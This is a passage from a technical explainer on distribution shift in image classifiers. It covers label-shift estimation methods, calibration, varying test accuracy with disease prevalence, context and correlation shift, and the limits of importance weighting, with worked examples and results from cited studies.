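For example, suppose a classifier gives every image either a 90% or a 10% chance of being a bicycle, and these probabilities are right in a source with equal numbers of cars and bicycles. In a target with 20% bicycles, the classifier gives the 90% output to 26% of the images. The average output is 0.26 × 90% + 0.74 × 10% = 30.8%, which becomes the new estimate. Correcting the outputs with this estimate and averaging again gives 24.3%. Repeating these steps gives 21.9%, then 20.8%, approaching the true 20%.

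The method works only if the probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, among source images to which it gives a 90% chance of being bicycles, 90% are bicycles. Many neural networks are overconfident. If the classifier in the example made the same mistakes but reported 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, expectation-maximisation would treat those probabilities as correct and adjust for almost no mistakes. It would estimate 25.5%, close to the uncorrected count of 26%. Black Box Shift Estimation would still return 20%, because it measures how often the classifier's answers are wrong and doesn't use the stated confidence.

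Saerens and colleagues compared expectation-maximisation with the confusion matrix method on three sets of medical records. They trained neural networks on equal numbers from both classes and tested them on data in which one class made up 20%:

| Dataset | Estimated share, expectation-maximisation | Estimated share, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by expectation-maximisation | Accuracy, corrected with true frequencies |
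|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Expectation-maximisation came closer to the true 20% in two of the three cases. The comparison may be unfair to the confusion matrix method, because the researchers measured the matrix on the training data, where a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. Lipton and colleagues avoid this by keeping half of the labelled data separate. An earlier paper, Latinne (2001), reports a gain of 5.8% in the classification rate when labelling maps from remote-sensing data, which suggests that the correction can also help when there are many classes.

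Correcting a classifier's outputs for label shift can slightly reduce accuracy if the class frequencies have not changed. On artificial data, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the new frequencies fit the target data significantly better than the old ones. In ten repetitions, the test detected every shift of 10 percentage points or more and raised no false alarms.

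### Calibration and the estimators of 2026

Recent work confirms how much calibration matters. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) compared several estimators on CIFAR-10 with a modern image network. They drew the target class frequencies at random. In the most extreme setting a few classes dominated, and in one draw four of the ten classes made up nearly 99% of the images.

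They also introduced an estimator called LEIP. It first counts the predicted classes of the images on which the classifier is most confident. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, corrects each output using the counts so far, and adds the resulting class to the counts. Because it uses only the most probable class for each image, it should depend less on exact probabilities than expectation-maximisation.

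The table gives the mean squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated weights in the extreme setting, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration and for the confusion matrix. The confusion matrix method refines Black Box Shift Estimation to limit the effect of noisy measurements.

| Calibration | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximisation | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
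| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature scaling with class offsets | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Vector scaling | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Temperature scaling divides all the classifier's raw scores by the same number, which makes an overconfident network's predictions less extreme but can't correct a tendency to favour one class over another. Adding a separate offset to each class's score can correct that tendency. Vector scaling uses these offsets and also multiplies each class's score by its own factor. With these methods, expectation-maximisation outperforms the confusion matrix method. Without calibration, expectation-maximisation does much worse.

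With ten equally common source classes, an error of 14.06 thousandths means an estimated class frequency is off by roughly 1.2 percentage points, and an error of 0.89 thousandths means it is off by about 0.3 points. Simply counting the uncalibrated classifier's answers gave an error of about 2.2 points. So even the uncalibrated estimators were fairly accurate in this test, which again used artificial label shift.

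When Zhang and colleagues used the better estimates to correct the classifier's outputs, accuracy rose slightly under the extreme shift and barely changed under milder ones. Under the extreme shift, however, average recall over all classes fell considerably, because the corrected classifier recognised fewer images from rare classes. Whether the correction is an improvement depends on how much those classes matter.

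An estimate is more useful if the developer knows how far off it could be. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, calculate a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around every entry in the confusion matrix and every observed answer rate, then keep all sets of weights that are compatible with these intervals. They use linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each weight among those sets.

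A simplified version of the car and bicycle example illustrates the idea. Suppose the target rate of "bicycle" answers is between 20% and 25%, the recall for bicycles is between 89% and 92%, and the classifier mistakes between 4.5% and 6.5% of cars for bicycles. The lowest share of bicycles comes from combining the lowest answer rate with the highest values for the other two:

(20% − 6.5%) / (92% − 6.5%) = 15.8%

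The opposite choices give (25% − 4.5%) / (89% − 4.5%) = 24.3%. If all three intervals are right, the true share lies between these limits.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the shift is a label shift, their ranges contain the true weights with at least the chosen probability for any number of images. The ranges are never wider than those of an earlier method that carried the intervals through each step of solving the equations. On artificial data with 200 or more classes, the earlier method's ranges were nearly 2,000 times as wide on average.

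The ranges matter when a system uses the weights to show how uncertain a prediction is, by returning a list of classes meant to include the true one in at least 90% of cases. In a simulation with only 100 source and 100 target images, lists based on a single estimate of the weights often fell short of 90%. Lists that allowed for the whole range of weights reached 90% in the paper's experiments, but they were longer.

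One test used a real shift, from driving scenes in Singapore to driving scenes in Boston. Even with the true weights, the lists contained the right class less than 90% of the time. The true weights would have been enough if only the class frequencies had changed, so this is evidence that the images within classes differed too. The wider ranges still reached 90%, but the researchers warn that this was partly because the extra width made up for some of the difference within classes. This margin shrinks as more data make the ranges narrower.

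### New classes and weak classifiers

Every class in the target must also occur in the source. A source class can be absent from the target, because its weight is then zero, but a new class has no finite weight because its source frequency is zero. Suppose the target contains 20% bicycles, 70% cars and 10% electric scooters, a class missing from the source, and the classifier labels 80% of the scooters as bicycles. It then predicts "bicycle" for about 30% of the images, and Black Box Shift Estimation returns 28.8% bicycles instead of 20%. The equations include only the two known classes, so the method divides the scooters between them.

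The method also needs an invertible confusion matrix, which means that the equations have exactly one solution. With two classes, the matrix is invertible unless the classifier predicts "bicycle" equally often for cars and bicycles. With many classes, it may not be invertible because the classifier never predicts a rare class. The classifier can be wrong most of the time, as long as its mistakes follow a different pattern for each class.

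Unlike the other assumptions, the invertibility of the confusion matrix is easy to check before any target data arrive, because the matrix is computed from source data. Lipton and colleagues suggest leaving all the weights at 1 if the matrix's smallest singular value is too close to zero. Developers can also use the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels, or merge classes that it cannot separate and estimate their combined frequency.

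Sampling error can also produce impossible results. If bicycles are very rare and the classifier happens to label 5% of the target images "bicycle", the shortcut gives (5% − 5.5%) / 85%, or about −0.6%. Using a negative weight in training would reward the classifier for mistakes, so Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero.

### Disease prevalence as a hard case

The assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed is harder to check. If the confusion matrix is invertible, the equations have a solution even when the assumption is false, and that solution may look normal. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source images by the estimated w(y) and comparing them with the target images, using measurements other than the classifier's predictions. If only the class frequencies have changed, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. A larger mismatch shows that the assumption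 is false, but the sets can also match when it is false if the measurements don't capture what changed.

Medical diagnosis, as in the pneumonia example, is the standard case of label shift. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. These are the recalls of the two classes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating both as stable when a disease becomes more or less common, though it notes in passing that they can vary in practice.

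Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's sensitivity and specificity often vary with how common a disease is. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose is above a cut-off, and a slightly inaccurate test mostly misclassifies people close to that cut-off. Where diabetes is rare, a larger share of the people who have it are only just above the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. A smaller share of healthy people are just below it, so fewer of them get false alarms. In the researchers' simulation, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30% as the disease became more or less common.

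In this situation, p(y) and p(x|y) change for the same reason. When average glucose rises in a population, more people have diabetes and the typical case is more severe. The label "diabetes" covers both mild and severe cases, and their proportions can change.

Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a hospital study that compared clearly infected patients with orthopaedic patients, both sensitivity and specificity were 97%. In the general population, where 10% had an infection, sensitivity was 72% and specificity 92%. A doctor who relies on the hospital figures would calculate that a patient with a positive result has a 78% chance of infection, when the real chance is 50%.

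Black Box Shift Estimation would not solve this problem. The test is positive for 0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 8% = 14.4% of the general population. Using the hospital's rates, the method estimates that (14.4% − 3%) / (97% − 3%) = 12.1% of people are infected. This is close to the true 10%, but only because the missed infections and the extra false alarms partly cancel. The estimated chance of infection after a positive result would be 82%, even further from the real 50%. If only 1% of people were infected and the test had the same error rates, the method would estimate 6%.

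It is less clear how often this happens with real tests. Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, about a third of the meta-analyses showed a significant association, and specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each additional percentage point of prevalence. A 20-point difference in prevalence could therefore go with a 2% to 10% drop in specificity. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, note that changes in sensitivity followed no clear pattern in the earlier research. Fixed recalls may be a reasonable approximation for many tests, but a developer can't assume them without checking.

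The same difficulty appears with medical images. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Adaptation with Calibration of Medical Image Classification Nets*, trained a network to judge the stage of liver disease from CT scans and tested it at two other hospitals. They attribute its poorer results there to different frequencies of the five stages. However, the index they used to measure performance, which they describe as unaffected by class frequencies, still fell by 12.9% at one hospital and 27.5% at the other. If scans within each stage had looked the same across hospitals, the index should have changed only by chance. Chance may have contributed, since the two hospitals supplied only 99 and 50 cases, but a change in p(x|y) is at least as plausible an explanation.

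Performance improved when the researchers made the training frequencies more like those at the first hospital. This suggests that class frequencies mattered, but other differences between the hospitals may also have had an effect, such as their scanners or the severity of cases within each stage.

One way to relax the assumption is to divide each class into subclasses. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method that estimates how common each subclass is in the target, without needing the subclasses named beforehand. For a disease, the proportions of mild and severe cases can then change. The method still assumes that cases within each subclass look the same in source and target.

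## Context shift: when the setting of the images changes

Context shift is a change in p(c|y), the share of each context within a class. It alters the average over contexts given earlier:

p(x|y) = Σ p(c|y) p(x|y, c)

Bicycles at night, whose distribution is one of the p(x|y, c), look as they did before, but they make up a larger or smaller share of all bicycle images. If the class frequencies stay the same, the target distribution is

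q(x, y) = p(y) Σ q(c|y) p(x|y, c)

Suppose that night images rise from 10% to 50% of each class, and that half the images still show cars and half show bicycles. The classifier from the earlier example recognises 95% of both classes by day, but 90% of cars and 50% of bicycles at night. Its recalls become:

cars: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 90% = 92.5%

bicycles: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

Accuracy is the average of the two, 82.5%, down from 92.5%. Almost all of the loss comes from bicycles, whose recall falls by 18 points, while recall for cars falls by 2. A label shift could not have caused this drop, because it would have left accuracy between 90.5% and 94.5%. If every image were taken at night, accuracy would be 70%.

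The calculation assumes that p(x|y, c) stays fixed. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption. It describes each image by a list of attributes, including the label, and treats a shift as a change in how often each combination of attributes occurs. The distribution of images for a given combination stays the same.

Whether this is realistic depends on how much c includes. If c only distinguishes day from night, a rainy month can change how bicycles look at night, because wet roads reflect bicycle lamps. If c includes everything that shapes an image apart from its label, p(x|y, c) can't change, but then every change in p(x|y) counts as a context shift and the definition rules nothing out. The definition is therefore testable only once someone has specified the contexts.

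Authors also use the term in different senses. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) counts only the background as context. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2022) uses "context shift" for surroundings that differ between parts of the world. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "contextual shift" for a change in a system's whole situation, such as a self-driving car that has to take a tunnel because a bridge is closed. A change in p(c|y) can include changes in light, weather and the camera, which alter the pixels of the object itself as well as the background.

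### Three ways the contexts can change

The proportions of known contexts can change the same way in every class, as in the calculation above. The loss then depends on how well the classifier handles each context and how much the proportions change. Wiles and colleagues call this shift "low-data drift" when images that were rare in the source become common in the target.

A context can also become tied to a different class. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) arranged photographs of animals and vehicles this way. Their training images included 790 vehicles and 30 animals on snow, while their test images included 10 and 90. A classifier that associates snow with vehicles does well on the training images and badly on the test images. Wiles and colleagues call the association a "spurious correlation".

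Setpal and Liu tested this effect on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which all the training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. A standard image network correctly classified 98% of images with the usual backgrounds, but only 41% when the backgrounds were swapped, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Such a network scores a class by adding up contributions from different regions of the image, so the score can be split into a part from the bird and a part from the background. On average, the background accounted for 46% of the score. Ordinary training rewards any contribution that helps to separate the classes, and in these training images the background separates them perfectly. After the swap, the background's contribution counts towards the wrong class.

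Finally, the target can contain a context that was absent from the training data. Wiles and colleagues call this "unseen data shift" and treat it as the extreme case of low-data drift. If the source has no images in fog, its p(c|y) is zero for fog, and it gives no direct information about what bicycles in fog look like or how many the classifier would recognise.

In practice, there is no sharp line between a rare context and a new one. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that the training set of BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, has 12,454 images from clear days and 48 from foggy days. If one street scene in twenty contained a bicycle, two or three of the foggy images would contain one. The validation set has only five foggy daytime images, so a single mistake would change the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

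Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) make a similar division in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. They treat the data as a mixture of "domains", such as hospitals, cameras or regions. They use "subpopulation shift" for cases where the known domains occur in new proportions, and "domain generalization" for cases where all the target domains are new. They too point out that a domain can be present in the training data but so rare that neither description fits the problem well.

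### When p(y|x) changes too

As the night image with a single white light showed, a context shift can leave p(y|x) fixed, which makes it a covariate shift, or change it. To find out which, we can write the probability of a label as an average over the contexts that could have produced the image:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|x, c)

p(y|x, c) ∝ p(y|c) p(x|y, c)

Since p(x|y, c) is fixed, p(y|x) can change only if p(c|x) or p(y|c) changes. p(c|x) is the probability that image x comes from context c, and p(y|c) is the frequency of class y in that context.

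If night images become more common in both classes by the same factor, the proportions of cars and bicycles among them stay the same, so p(y|c) doesn't change. If we can also see from each image whether it is day or night, p(c|x) is always zero or one and doesn't change either. This is then a covariate shift, even for unclear images.

The result can differ if the image doesn't reveal its context, as with the distant smudge that could be a cyclist or a small car. Suppose the smudge is always a cyclist in one city and always a car in another, and such smudges are equally common in both cities. If the second city's share rises from 10% to 50% of the images in each class, the chance that a smudge is a cyclist falls from 90% to 50%. So p(y|x) has changed even though the class frequencies within each city haven't.

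If a context becomes tied to a different class, p(y|c) changes. Suppose the source and target each contain equal numbers of cars and bicycles. In the source, 18% of the cars and 2% of the bicycles appear at night, and in the target these shares are reversed. Cars then make up 90% of night images in the source but only 10% in the target, and these are also the chances that an image too dark to show anything is of a car.

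If each bird is clearly visible, swapping the backgrounds in Waterbirds doesn't change the correct labels, so the swap is a covariate shift. The classifier still does worse than chance. Because p(y|x) is fixed, one rule could label both source and target images correctly, but training may not find it, since a rule based on the background can fit the training images just as well.

The source data contain no images comparable to those from a new context, so there is no earlier p(y|x) to compare with the new one. Researchers usually assume that the labelling rule carries over. Hodge and colleagues, for example, list a classifier trained on daytime images and used at night as a case of covariate shift. The assumption is sensible if people can still recognise the objects, but source data alone cannot confirm it.

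### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues try to measure how much of each change a dataset contains. They consider features z that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane, and divide them according to whether they occur in both distributions. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two:

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label:

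correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

The sum runs over the classes. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and assume equal class frequencies in source and target, which the researchers achieve by resampling the images.

With contexts in place of z and sums in place of integrals, the measures give these values for cars and bicycles:

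| Change | Source | Target | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More night images | 10% of each class at night | 50% of each class at night | 0 | 0 |
| Night tied to the other class | 18% of cars and 2% of bicycles at night | 2% of cars and 18% of bicycles at night | 0 | 0.16 |
| New context | No fog | 20% of each class in fog | 0.1 | 0 |

An unseen context therefore produces diversity shift, and a context tied to a different class produces correlation shift. An increase in night images alone produces neither, because night occurs in both distributions and is equally common among cars and bicycles in each, but it still lowers the example classifier's accuracy by 10 points. The second change reduces the same classifier's accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 94.1% to 90.9%, although a classifier that had learned to treat darkness as a sign of a car would lose more. Ye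 and colleagues warn that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how hard it is to handle.

Nobody can list all the features of real photographs, so the researchers train a network to tell source images from target images, given the label. They then estimate the distribution of the network's internal features in each set. A feature counts as absent from a set if its estimated density there is almost zero, so a very rare context may be counted as new.

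One of the two shifts dominated in most of the datasets they measured. For photographs of wild animals from different camera locations, diversity shift was 0.92 and correlation shift was 0.00. For the animals and vehicles on snow and other backgrounds, diversity shift was 0.11 and correlation shift was 0.24. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for the large ImageNet photo collection, had a correlation shift of 0.49, although people can barely see a difference between the two collections. These figures are rough, and one estimate, for tissue images from different hospitals, was 1.07 with an error of 0.80, although the theoretical maximum is 1.

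Diversity shift and correlation shift may need different remedies. In 2021, Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training with 15 methods designed to cope with shifts, mostly using a small image network. No method was consistently better than ordinary training on both kinds of dataset. Three methods ranked above ordinary training for diversity shift and below it for correlation shift, and two did the opposite. The gains were mostly small, so the rankings may not hold for larger networks.

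Both shifts can occur at once, and their effects don't simply add up. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) studied this, including in images of skin cancer, and found that networks learned useful features even from heavily biased data but still relied on misleading ones when the test images contained them. Unfamiliar patterns in the test images could reduce this reliance. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) started from the three categories of Wiles and colleagues and examined them in combination.

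### GeoNet: separating context from classes and objects

Photographs from different parts of the world can differ in class frequencies, surroundings and the objects themselves. *GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) tries to separate these differences using photographs from the United States and Asia, sorted by GPS location and collected mostly through the photo-sharing site Flickr. One dataset covers 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and markets, and the other covers 600 kinds of object, such as candles and brooms.

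They divide each image into a foreground f, which contains the main objects, and a background b, which contains the rest. Probability theory then gives

p(x, y) = p(b|y) p(f|b, y) p(y)

They also assume that, within a class, the foreground is independent of the background. This removes b from the middle factor:

p(x, y) = p(b|y) p(f|y) p(y)

The researchers call a change in p(b|y) "context shift", a change in p(f|y) "design shift" and a change in p(y) "prior shift". In Asia, for example, a market may have different buildings around it (context shift), a castle may have a different shape (design shift), and baseball stadiums may be less common (prior shift).

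The independence assumption is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose half the pictures of candles show birthday candles on cakes and half show altar candles in churches. If foreground and background were independent, a quarter of the pictures would show birthday candles in churches. Separating foreground from background also works less well for light and weather, which affect the whole image. Nightfall darkens both the road and the bicycle, so in GeoNet's terms it changes both context and design.

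To find out how much the class frequencies matter, Kalluri and colleagues made a balanced version of each dataset. They kept about 200 to 300 images per class and dropped classes with fewer, which left about three quarters of the classes. They then trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on American images and tested it on images from both regions:

| Dataset | Accuracy, United States | Accuracy, Asia | Drop (points) |
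|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, original | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.08 |
| Scenes, balanced | 55.52% | 42.60% | 12.92 |
| Objects, original | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.37 |
| Objects, balanced | 52.72% | 37.30% | 15.42 |

Balancing reduced the drop by about 36% for scenes and 20% for objects. For scenes, this was mainly because accuracy in Asia rose by more than 6 points. For objects, accuracy in Asia rose by only 0.3 points, and the drop shrank mainly because accuracy in the United States fell, which may just reflect the smaller training set. The evidence that class frequencies contributed to the drop is therefore better for scenes than for objects, though removing a quarter of the classes may also have helped reduce the drop for scenes.

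The test gives stronger evidence that class frequencies weren't the whole explanation. Most of the drop remained after balancing, so p(x|y) must have differed between the regions. But the remaining drops of 12.92 and 15.42 points include the effects of both context and object design, which the test can't separate.

The drop in accuracy also differed between groups of objects. Kalluri and colleagues say that animals look much the same in both regions but live in different habitats and weather. Accuracy for animals still fell considerably, which suggests that context had an effect. It also fell for equipment and household objects, whose designs vary more. It fell least for food such as bottled water and ice cream, which changed little in appearance or context. These accounts of what changed in each group are the researchers' descriptions, not measurements.

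Individual mistakes fit both explanations. The network relied on the background when it labelled a kitchen in Asia an art studio. In another image, it located an oil lamp correctly but labelled it a bouquet.

The researchers also tested eight domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled images from the target as well as labelled images from the source. None was more accurate than the unadapted network on either dataset, in either direction. For scenes, the best method reached 34.68% accuracy in Asia, compared with 36.27% without adaptation. These results date from 2023, but they show that methods that had worked on earlier benchmarks, where images differed mainly in style, could reduce accuracy on these photographs.

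### Hard cases for the definition

Whether something counts as context depends on the label. *Context is All You Need* (2026) includes a picture of a cow on a beach, which an image classifier confidently labelled as a French bulldog. The correct label is "cow" and the beach is context, but these roles would swap if the task were to recognise places. Replacing the sand with grass would be a context shift for a classifier of animals, but it would change the correct answer for a classifier of places.

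Kalluri and colleagues face this problem with their scenes. For the class "living room", they treat sofas and tables as foreground, and floors and walls as background. Yet walls are part of what makes a place a room, and the researchers note that context may help to classify scenes. A classifier that ignored all backgrounds might work better in unfamiliar surroundings but would lose much of the evidence for the label. For scenes, it makes more sense to use "context" only for things that could change without changing the kind of place, such as the weather or the camera.

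Backgrounds can also help identify objects. If a distant bird is just a dark shape, water behind it makes a waterbird more likely. Using the background improves accuracy as long as waterbirds remain more common on water. It does harm only if that relationship changes, so the source data can't show whether a classifier should use it.

New subtypes of a class are another difficult case. Suppose cargo bicycles, which have a large box in front, rise from 2% to 20% of all bicycles. The label is still "bicycle", so the subtype counts as part of c and the change is a context shift, though most people wouldn't call a cargo box the setting of a bicycle. Prabhu and colleagues distinguish such changes within a category from context shift and call them "subpopulation shift", while Kalluri and colleagues would call them "design shift".

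Whether a change counts as context shift or label shift also depends on how finely the developer divides the classes. If "cargo bicycle" had its own label, the same change would be a label shift, as long as each kind of bicycle looked the same as before. The same goes for the mild and severe cases of diabetes discussed earlier.

A new camera differs from the others in many ways at once, including its height, lens, viewing angle and surroundings. Koh and colleagues train classifiers on photographs from some of the 323 cameras in the WILDS wildlife dataset and test them on photographs from others. If the context c is the camera's number, every test camera is a new context. If c is instead a description such as "low angle, open grassland, infrared flash", the training images may already include each of these features, and the new camera may only combine them differently or show them in different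 proportions. Whether the same photographs come from a new context therefore depends on how we describe the context.

### When more night images do no harm

A context shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on driving scenes from BDD100K to predict whether each of nine kinds of object, including bicycles, cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in an image. About half of the 64,993 training images were taken in daytime. Accuracy was 87.1% on test images with a similar mixture and 89.7% on a test set with no daytime images.

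Earlier studies had found that networks did worse at night when they had to mark the exact outline or position of objects. Koh and colleagues suggest that their own task was easier, because a pair of tail lights may be enough to show that a car is present, but not exactly where it ends. The classifier's training data also included tens of thousands of images not taken in daytime, so the test changed the proportions of known contexts without introducing a new one.

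However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of darkness. If fewer pedestrians and cyclists are out at night, a classifier that usually predicts "no" for them will be right more often, even if it is no better at recognising them. Accuracy averaged over nine yes-or-no questions can therefore rise while recall for cyclists falls. The result shows that overall accuracy doesn't have to fall when the context changes a lot, but not that the classifier recognised each kind of object equally well by day and at night.

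Images taken at night can be easier to classify than images taken by day. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with one network for night images and another for daytime images. The night network reached 98% accuracy and the daytime network 94%. The developers attribute the difference to the more uniform backgrounds at night. The two networks had an overall accuracy of 96%, compared with 91% for a single network trained on both kinds of image.

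The benchmark *ContextShift* (2026) tests object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them, and varies how strongly each object is associated with its background. Detectors did best when the association was moderate and worse when it was very weak or very strong, so a more typical background does not always help. When detectors failed, they tended to miss objects rather than report them with lower confidence.

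## Why weighting works for classes and breaks down for context

Importance weights correct a label shift with one number per class. The same method should also work for context in principle. If night images are five times as common in the target as in the source, each night image in the source counts five times. The argument against this rests on four claims. First, the developer has to know the ratio of target to source probability for whatever changed. Second, contexts combine into more groups than any dataset can fill. Third, weights that depend on many features become so unequal that only a few images have much effect. Fourth, a context that never occurs in the source has no weight. Each claim is true under some conditions, and there is a reasonable objection to each.

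### The ratio that weighting needs

When the context changes as well as the class frequencies, the weight has to cover both:

w(c, y) = q(c, y) / p(c, y) = q(y) / p(y) × q(c|y) / p(c|y)

If p(x|y, c) stays fixed, this weight turns source averages into target averages, just as the class weight does under label shift:

q(x, y, c) = q(c, y) p(x|y, c) = w(c, y) p(x, y, c)

In the example where night images rise from 10% to 50% of each class while the class frequencies stay the same, night images get a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and day images get 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The correction needs only two weights, as it did for a label shift between cars and bicycles.

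To calculate them, the developer has to know which source images show night and how common night is in the target. The camera's clock can supply both. If the mix of cars and bicycles also differs between day and night, the developer can run Black Box Shift Estimation separately on the day and night images, because only the class frequencies can change within a fixed context. At night the classifier labels 50% of bicycles and 10% of cars as bicycles, so the shortcut formula divides by 0.40, compared with 0.90 by day, which makes the night estimate less precise.

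Without a record of the context, the developer has to weight each whole image by q(x) / p(x). A common way to estimate this ratio is to train a second classifier to tell source images from target images. If this classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the target, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This weight is correct only under covariate shift, when p(y|x) stays fixed. It also requires accurate probabilities for images of 120,000 numbers each, whereas a class weight requires only counts.

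But the ratio can be much simpler than the image. If every picture clearly shows day or night and nothing else has changed, q(x) / p(x) takes just two values, 5 and 0.56, and the second classifier only has to recognise darkness. The ratio becomes hard to estimate when many things change at once, or when the few things that change are barely visible in the image.

### How quickly groups multiply

Each yes-or-no attribute that the developer records, such as night, rain or snow, doubles the number of groups. With 10 classes and 10 attributes there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 groups, and with 20 attributes there are more than 10 million. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, which would be spread as follows:

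| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Average number of images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 320 | 156 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5 |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 0.005 |

Real images are spread less evenly than this. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the group sizes of 12 datasets. One of them, NICO++, has photographs of 60 classes in six contexts, which makes 360 groups. Its 62,657 training images average 174 per group, but the largest group has 811 and the smallest has none.

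The developer doesn't always need a separate weight for every group. If the attributes vary independently within each class, the weight is a product, with a₁, a₂ and so on for the attributes:

w(c, y) = q(y) / p(y) × q(a₁|y) / p(a₁|y) × q(a₂|y) / p(a₂|y) × …

With 10 classes and 10 attributes, the independence assumption leaves 100 attribute rates and nine class frequencies to estimate in the target, instead of 10,239 group frequencies. Yang and colleagues make this assumption in their framework, following Wiles and colleagues. It is only roughly true of photographs, since snow, grey skies and early darkness tend to occur together. A developer could combine them into a single attribute called "season".

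Many attributes may also not have changed. If only the share of night images differs, the other nine ratios equal 1 and the developer can ignore them. The count of 10,240 is therefore an upper limit. But to get below it, the developer must either record the attributes or have a good reason to believe which ones stayed the same.

### What unequal weights cost

Weighted averages are less precise than ordinary ones because a few heavy images dominate them. The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted images that would give about the same precision:

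effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² ≈ n / (mean of w²)

When the classes change from 50/50 to 80/20, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36. The effective sample size is 1 / 1.36, or about 74%, of the original, so 2,000 labelled images are equivalent to about 1,470. When night rises from 10% to 50%, the mean squared weight is 2.78, and the 2,000 images are equivalent to 720. The loss is larger only because night was rare in the source, and a class that rose from 10% to 50% would cause the same loss.

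Weighting becomes difficult when many attributes change at once. If the attributes are independent, their mean squared weights multiply. Ten attributes that each go from 50/50 to 80/20 have a combined mean squared weight of 1.36¹⁰, or about 22, which cuts the effective sample size to less than 5% of the original. With twenty attributes, it falls to about 0.2%. So even if the product formula makes the weights easy to estimate, they may be too unequal to use.

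The same happens with numerical features. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves from 0 in the source to 0.5 in the target. The weight of an image with feature value x is exp(0.5x − 0.125), and the mean squared weight works out as exp(0.25), or 1.28. For d independent features that all move this far, it is exp(0.25d). The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier for telling source images from target images:

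| Features | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the sample | Accuracy at telling source from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 78% | 60% |
| 10 | 12 | 8% | 79% |
| 100 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 1 in 70 billion | 99.4% |

With 100 features, a developer would need about 7 trillion source images to get an effective sample of 100. Each feature alone reveals little about whether an image comes from the source or the target, but all 100 together make it nearly certain. Almost every source image then has a weight close to zero, and the rare one that looks like a target image has a very large weight.

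Statisticians face the same problem when they compare treated and untreated people. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) examine a condition called strict overlap. Applied to source and target data, it requires that an example with any given features have a probability of at least η of coming from each. If the source and target are equally large and η is 0.1, every weight lies between 1/9 and 9.

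They prove that strict overlap limits how much the averages of the features can differ, and that the limit can become very tight when there are many features. For d independent features with a standard deviation of 1 and η = 0.1, the average difference can be at most √(7.11 / d). This is 0.84 standard deviations for 10 features and 0.27 for 100. For the 120,000 numbers in a small photograph, it is less than 0.01. (Normal features, as in the table above, never satisfy strict overlap unless the two distributions are identical, because their weights have no upper limit.)

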